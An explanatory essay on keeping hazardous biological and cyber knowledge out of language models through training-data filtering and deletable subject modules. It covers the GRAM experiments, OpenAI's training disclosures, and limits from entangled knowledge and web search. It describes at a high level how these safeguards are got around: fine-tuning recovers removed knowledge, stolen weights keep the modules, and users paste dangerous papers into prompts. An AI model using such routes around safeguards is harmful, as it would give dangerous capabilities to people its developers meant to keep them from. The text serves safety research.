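In one experiment, researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to test dangerous abilities. When placeholders replaced medical text in the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.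 Both effects grew with model size.

After further training to answer questions, the largest token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. This is evidence against the worry that a model must know a dangerous subject to decline questions about it.

However, medical vocabulary is easy to recognise, and the few sentences that make a biology paper dangerous may be much harder for a classifier to pick out.

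### Knowledge in removable parts

A filter has to catch nearly all the unwanted text, because the model learns from whatever gets through. Shilov and colleagues instead let the model learn everything, but try to confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network they can delete. In a model trained on Wikipedia, they set aside some weights for biology.

- When the text is clearly about biology, the program updates only the biology weights.
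- When the text is clearly about something else, the program switches the biology weights off and updates the others.
- When the classifier is unsure, the program updates all the weights.

After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because biology text that the classifier misses still tends to change mainly the biology weights. It slowed learning of other subjects by 6%. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU.

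Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The output of a layer with four such subjects is

core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄

where each m is 1 if the developer keeps the module and 0 if not. One training run therefore gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With data filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each.

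The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module learned from material on its subject, and the general weights also learned from about half of that material. This made the separation less strict but improved performance on the subject. Deleting a module still worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The gap between having a module and lacking it grew as models went from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

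GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

The method would suit a company that releases a model's weights, because it could delete the modules before release. A company that runs a chat service could keep the modules for vetted users, but anyone who stole a complete copy of the weights would also get them.

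### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data for one of its open-weight models, according to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The company reused an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that there were hints of similar filtering for GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

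The documents on newer models are less specific. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions classifiers that help "prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety". It lists keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers as possible ways to remove illegal content. The summary doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, or the share of text that OpenAI removed.

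In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers reported filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had removed it or how they had checked the result. Biderman attributes the secrecy to competition and to worries about copyright.

Astra's training text also includes material written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The developer has to filter this material too, or it could reintroduce information that was removed from the web pages in the training data.

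OpenAI's recent models do well on WMDP, but this doesn't prove that the company's filters fail, because they may remove only documents more dangerous than anything the benchmark covers.

### Facts that follow from permitted facts

A filter can't easily stop a model from working out information that its training data only implies, such as the toxic formulas that someone could derive from school chemistry. Models can also learn more from scraps than one might expect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a model that had seen no children's stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. Much of that ability was probably general English, but the result shows how much a model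 can learn from related text.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Filtering had a greater effect in larger models, up to a few billion weights, but these experiments measured how well the models predicted text on the missing subject. A far more capable model might predict virology papers badly and still reason from general biology to a useful answer, which is close to what O'Brien fears.

### A skill that comes from ordinary programming

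Cybersecurity is a harder case than virology. If a lift's control program accepts floor numbers from 0 to 10 in a building whose top floor is 9, a programmer who can correct the mistake can also see that someone might trigger it on purpose. Fixing the mistake and exploiting it both depend on reading code carefully and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend.

OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's training data includes source code and technical documentation. OpenAI could leave out tutorials on attacks, but the model might still learn most of what it needs to attack systems from ordinary programs and their bug fixes. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to remove so much code that the model would be of little use to programmers.

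The results with GRAM don't resolve this problem. The researchers trained its cybersecurity module on research papers and the general part of the network on ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but they didn't test whether it became worse at finding security flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

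Filtering has also worked poorly against toxic language and models' tendency to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Finding flaws in software also requires precise knowledge, but much of the code in the training data may contribute to it.

### Knowledge that defenders need

Even when a developer can isolate a dangerous subject, some people may have legitimate uses for it. Making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a biological weapon, so filtering out that knowledge makes the model less useful for both.

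O'Brien and colleagues' main comparison hardly measures this loss. They tested school and college biology separately, but left virology out of their measures of harmless knowledge because it overlapped too much with WMDP. Their finding that filtering preserved general abilities is therefore little evidence of how useful the filtered models would be to a virologist.

For vetted users, such as those in OpenAI's trusted access programmes, a developer could train a second, unfiltered model at great expense, or use something like GRAM. As a cheaper option, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the filtered model and letting trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material. The model's ability to use what it reads was a weakness in their open-book test, but it would be an advantage here.

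### Web search

ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI lists online research among the tasks it designed GPT-5.5 for. A search adds text from web pages to the conversation that the model reads, just as the open-book test added abstracts. If a page contains information that the filter removed from the training data, the model can use it for that answer.

It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the gain is probably limited, because someone with a search engine could find the same page without the model. But a model can also translate the page, explain it to a novice and combine it with other pages. This help matters most to people who would struggle to use the page alone.

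The open-book test may also overstate the danger. The researchers put the right abstract in the prompt, while a real user needs the model to find the right source among many wrong ones. A model trained on little virology may choose a bad source, and it may fail to detect errors on a page. Some practical laboratory knowledge may not be on the web.

A service like ChatGPT therefore still needs classifiers even if its developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights. They have to check whether a web page is safe to use and whether the resulting answer is safe to show, with the same trade-off between missed harm and false alarms as before. Switching off web search for sensitive subjects would not be enough either, because a user who has already found a paper can paste it into the prompt.
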